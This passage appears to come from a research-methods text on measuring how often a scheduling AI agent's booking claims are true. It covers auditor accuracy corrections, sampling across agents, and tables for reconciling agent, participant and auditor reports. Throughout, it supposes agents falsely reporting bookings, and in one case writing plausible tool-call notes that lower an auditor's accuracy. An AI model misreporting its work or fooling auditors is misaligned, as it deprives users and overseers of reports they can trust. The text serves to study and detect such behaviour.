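If an auditor with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .95 accepts 56% of bookings, we would estimate that the agent made (.56 + .95 − 1) / (.90 + .95 − 1) = .60, or about 60%, of its bookings. This is four percentage points more than the auditor accepted.

The margin of error has to include uncertainty about the auditor as well as about the sessions. With 1,000 sessions and 100 test cases of each kind, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 6 points. Treating the auditor's accuracy as exactly known would understate the margin at 4 points. Even an unlimited number of sessions would leave a margin of about 5 points, so extra test cases eventually reduce it more than extra sessions do. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each kind, and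 then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty, which in this example is real bookings.

A study that compares agents has to measure the auditor's accuracy separately for each one. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their bookings, but the second writes such plausible notes into its tool calls that the auditor's specificity falls from .95 to .75. The auditor would accept 56% of the first agent's bookings and 64% of the second's. If the researchers corrected both figures using the accuracy measured on the first agent, the second would appear to succeed 69% of the time.

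*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of how using the same judge accuracy figures for two models can bias a comparison between them. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of .38 for Qwen's answers but only .09 for Gemma's, which was not clearly better than chance. When Fiedler used one set of accuracy figures for both models, one comparison identified the wrong model as better with high confidence. The error grows as J falls, because the correction divides by J. Testing the judge separately on each agent's answers removes this bias, but if J is low, the corrected figure will still be too uncertain to be much use.

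### Why more sessions can't replace more agents

A thousand sessions with one scheduling agent can show how often that agent makes false claims. They can't show how often scheduling agents in general do so, because agents differ. If the researchers test several agents equally often, the standard error of the average rate is

√(variance between agents / number of agents + variance within agents / total number of sessions)

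Suppose agents falsely claim a booking in 25% of sessions on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between agents. Testing five agents for 200 sessions each gives a standard error of about 6.8 points for that average. Doubling the sessions to 400 per agent reduces the error by less than 0.1 points. Spreading the original 1,000 sessions over 20 agents reduces it to 3.6 points.

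Contreras followed the same principle. The 25 models gave more than 258,000 answers, but the factor analysis weighted each model equally, so the effective sample was 25. Participants who contribute more than one session need similar treatment, because someone who believes the agent once may tend to believe it again.

### What each pattern of answers may mean

Health researchers often have to compare questionnaires with interviews or observations. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain et al., 2010) describes a table for doing this, with one row per case and a column for each kind of data. It also describes a "triangulation protocol", in which researchers mark each comparison as agreement, partial agreement, dissonance or silence (a finding appears in one data set but not in another). In the scheduling study, each row would be one claim from one session,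 and a "can't tell" answer would count as silence.

When three sources each answer yes or no, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Five kinds of explanation cover most of them: the sources answered different questions, they saw different parts of the event, they shared an error, part of the record is missing, or a source gave a false report, intentionally or not. The table applies these explanations to the claim that the call is booked.

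| Agent | Participant | Auditor | Likely explanations | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The booking exists, or all three relied on the same false confirmation (shared error) | Check a random sample with the supplier |
| Yes | Yes | No | The participant believed a false report (shared error), or the entry is in another calendar (missing record) | Ask how the participant knew; search other calendars and the deletion history |
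| Yes | No | Yes | The participant never received the invitation (different vantage point), or meant that the time was wrong (different question) | Check delivery of the invitation; ask what was wrong |
| Yes | No | No | The agent gave a false report, or meant only that it had requested a time (different question) | Compare the agent's exact words with its log |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent wrongly reported failure, or the participant made the booking (different vantage point) | See who created the entry and when |
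| No | Yes | No | The participant assumed a booking (false report), or saw a confirmation that the auditor lacked (missing record) | Ask to see the confirmation |
| No | No | Yes | The auditor mistook an older entry for the new one (false report), or the booking went through after an error message (different vantage point) | Check when the entry was created; ask the other auditor |
| No | No | No | No booking exists, or all three relied on the same false error message (shared error) | Check a random sample with the supplier |

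The patterns suggest where to look but don't establish a cause. Researchers should usually check first whether everyone answered the same question, because that takes only a short conversation and can make the other checks unnecessary. *Beyond integration* (Krumsvik and Johansen, 2026) recommends a similar order, checking whether the sources make the same kind of claim, then whether they cover the same thing, people and period, before interpreting the difference. If the difference comes from a flaw in the study, researchers should correct it. If each source is sound and describes something different, researchers should keep the disagreement and explain it. The paper's framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different researchers would sort the same disagreements in the same way.

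One trial shows that searching for explanations can reveal a lot but can also go wrong. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a study of whether advice on welfare benefits improved the health and social lives of 126 people aged 60 or over. The researchers analysed the questionnaires and interviews separately before comparing them. The questionnaires showed almost no effect, but the 25 people interviewed said the advice had helped them in many ways.

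Moffatt and colleagues looked for weaknesses in each method, compared the two samples, collected more data, checked whether the advice had worked as planned and asked whether the two methods measured the same outcomes. They also considered whether such different methods should be expected to agree. Some people had received their money too late for it to affect their answers, and about 60% were already receiving benefits before the study. The questionnaires also didn't ask about some gains that people described, such as being able to afford help at home.

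Most of these explanations address why the questionnaires might have missed a real effect. The interviews were also open to doubt, because everyone interviewed viewed the advice positively, including people who had gained nothing from it, and gratitude may have influenced some of their answers. A later trial, *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, used the same six strategies, and its interviews again gave more positive results. Researchers studying an agent should look as hard for errors in the source they are inclined to believe as in the others.

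Participants can also give different answers in a questionnaire and an interview. In *'It just wasn’t going to be heard’*, people with diabetes and health professionals discussed a research project, first in separate meetings and then together. They reported on a questionnaire that they felt comfortable giving their opinions in every meeting, but observers saw signs of discomfort in the joint meeting, and participants admitted to it in interviews. Participants who rate the scheduling agent five out of five might have similar reservations, so the researchers should interview some participants from each pattern of agreement and disagreement, including those where all three sources agreed.

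Researchers may also classify the same disagreement differently. *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* describes a step in the triangulation protocol for recording these differences. Unresolved claims also belong in the published results. If auditors leave 50 of 1,000 bookings unresolved, the researchers can count all 50 as real and then all 50 as false, which gives a range five percentage points wide for the share of bookings that are real.

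### Ways to combine the sources

After the follow-up, the researchers still have to decide whether to combine the three reports into one result. Either choice can be defensible, depending on the conditions.

| Method | When it is defensible | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The sources rate the same quality on the same scale, and their errors are unrelated | The average may describe nobody's view |
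| Majority vote | The sources are independent, about equally accurate, and right more often than wrong on both true and false claims | The agent and a participant who believed it can outvote the auditor |
| Priority to one source | That source can observe the deciding evidence, and the researchers chose it in advance | Nobody looks for its errors |
| Statistical model | There are sessions with known outcomes, or at least four sources and good evidence about which of them share errors | A wrong assumption can give precise but false results |
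| Separate reporting | The reasons for disagreement matter to the reader | There is no single figure to compare |

Averaging might suit two auditors' ratings of an agent's politeness, but it makes little sense for deciding whether a booking exists. Averaging also treats disagreement as noise, and under the Operations Triad Model, researchers can do that only when they have evidence that the disagreement is error. A majority vote could settle disputes among three trained auditors, but it failed in the thousand-session example because the agent was so often wrong about its own failures.

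It is often reasonable to give one source priority on a particular claim, but no source should have priority on every claim. The auditor should have priority on whether the calendar contains an entry, and the participant on whether the time was convenient. A model is most useful when the researchers have verified some sessions, because they can then test its assumptions.

The best default is to report disagreements claim by claim, because totals can hide them. Suppose the agent reports 60 bookings in 100 sessions and the auditor also finds 60. If 20 of the agent's reported bookings were false and it missed 20 real ones, the totals would still match, but the agent and the auditor would disagree about 40 sessions. Combining different claims into one score causes a similar problem. For Lita, it would have hidden the split between taste and relationships. Ikeda and Ishikawa also found that the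 seven statements had low internal consistency, with a coefficient alpha of .52.

The strongest objection is that a long list of disagreements doesn't give a company choosing between two scheduling agents a figure to compare. The researchers can provide one by naming a main outcome in advance, such as the share of claimed bookings that really exist, and estimating it from the auditor's corrected verdicts. They can also publish the counts for all eight patterns, so that readers who prefer a majority vote can calculate it without losing the original disagreements, which can't be recovered from the vote alone.

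Reporting many claims also creates more chances for a false finding. The researchers should therefore draw firm conclusions only about the claims they listed before the study and check any surprising result in new sessions.
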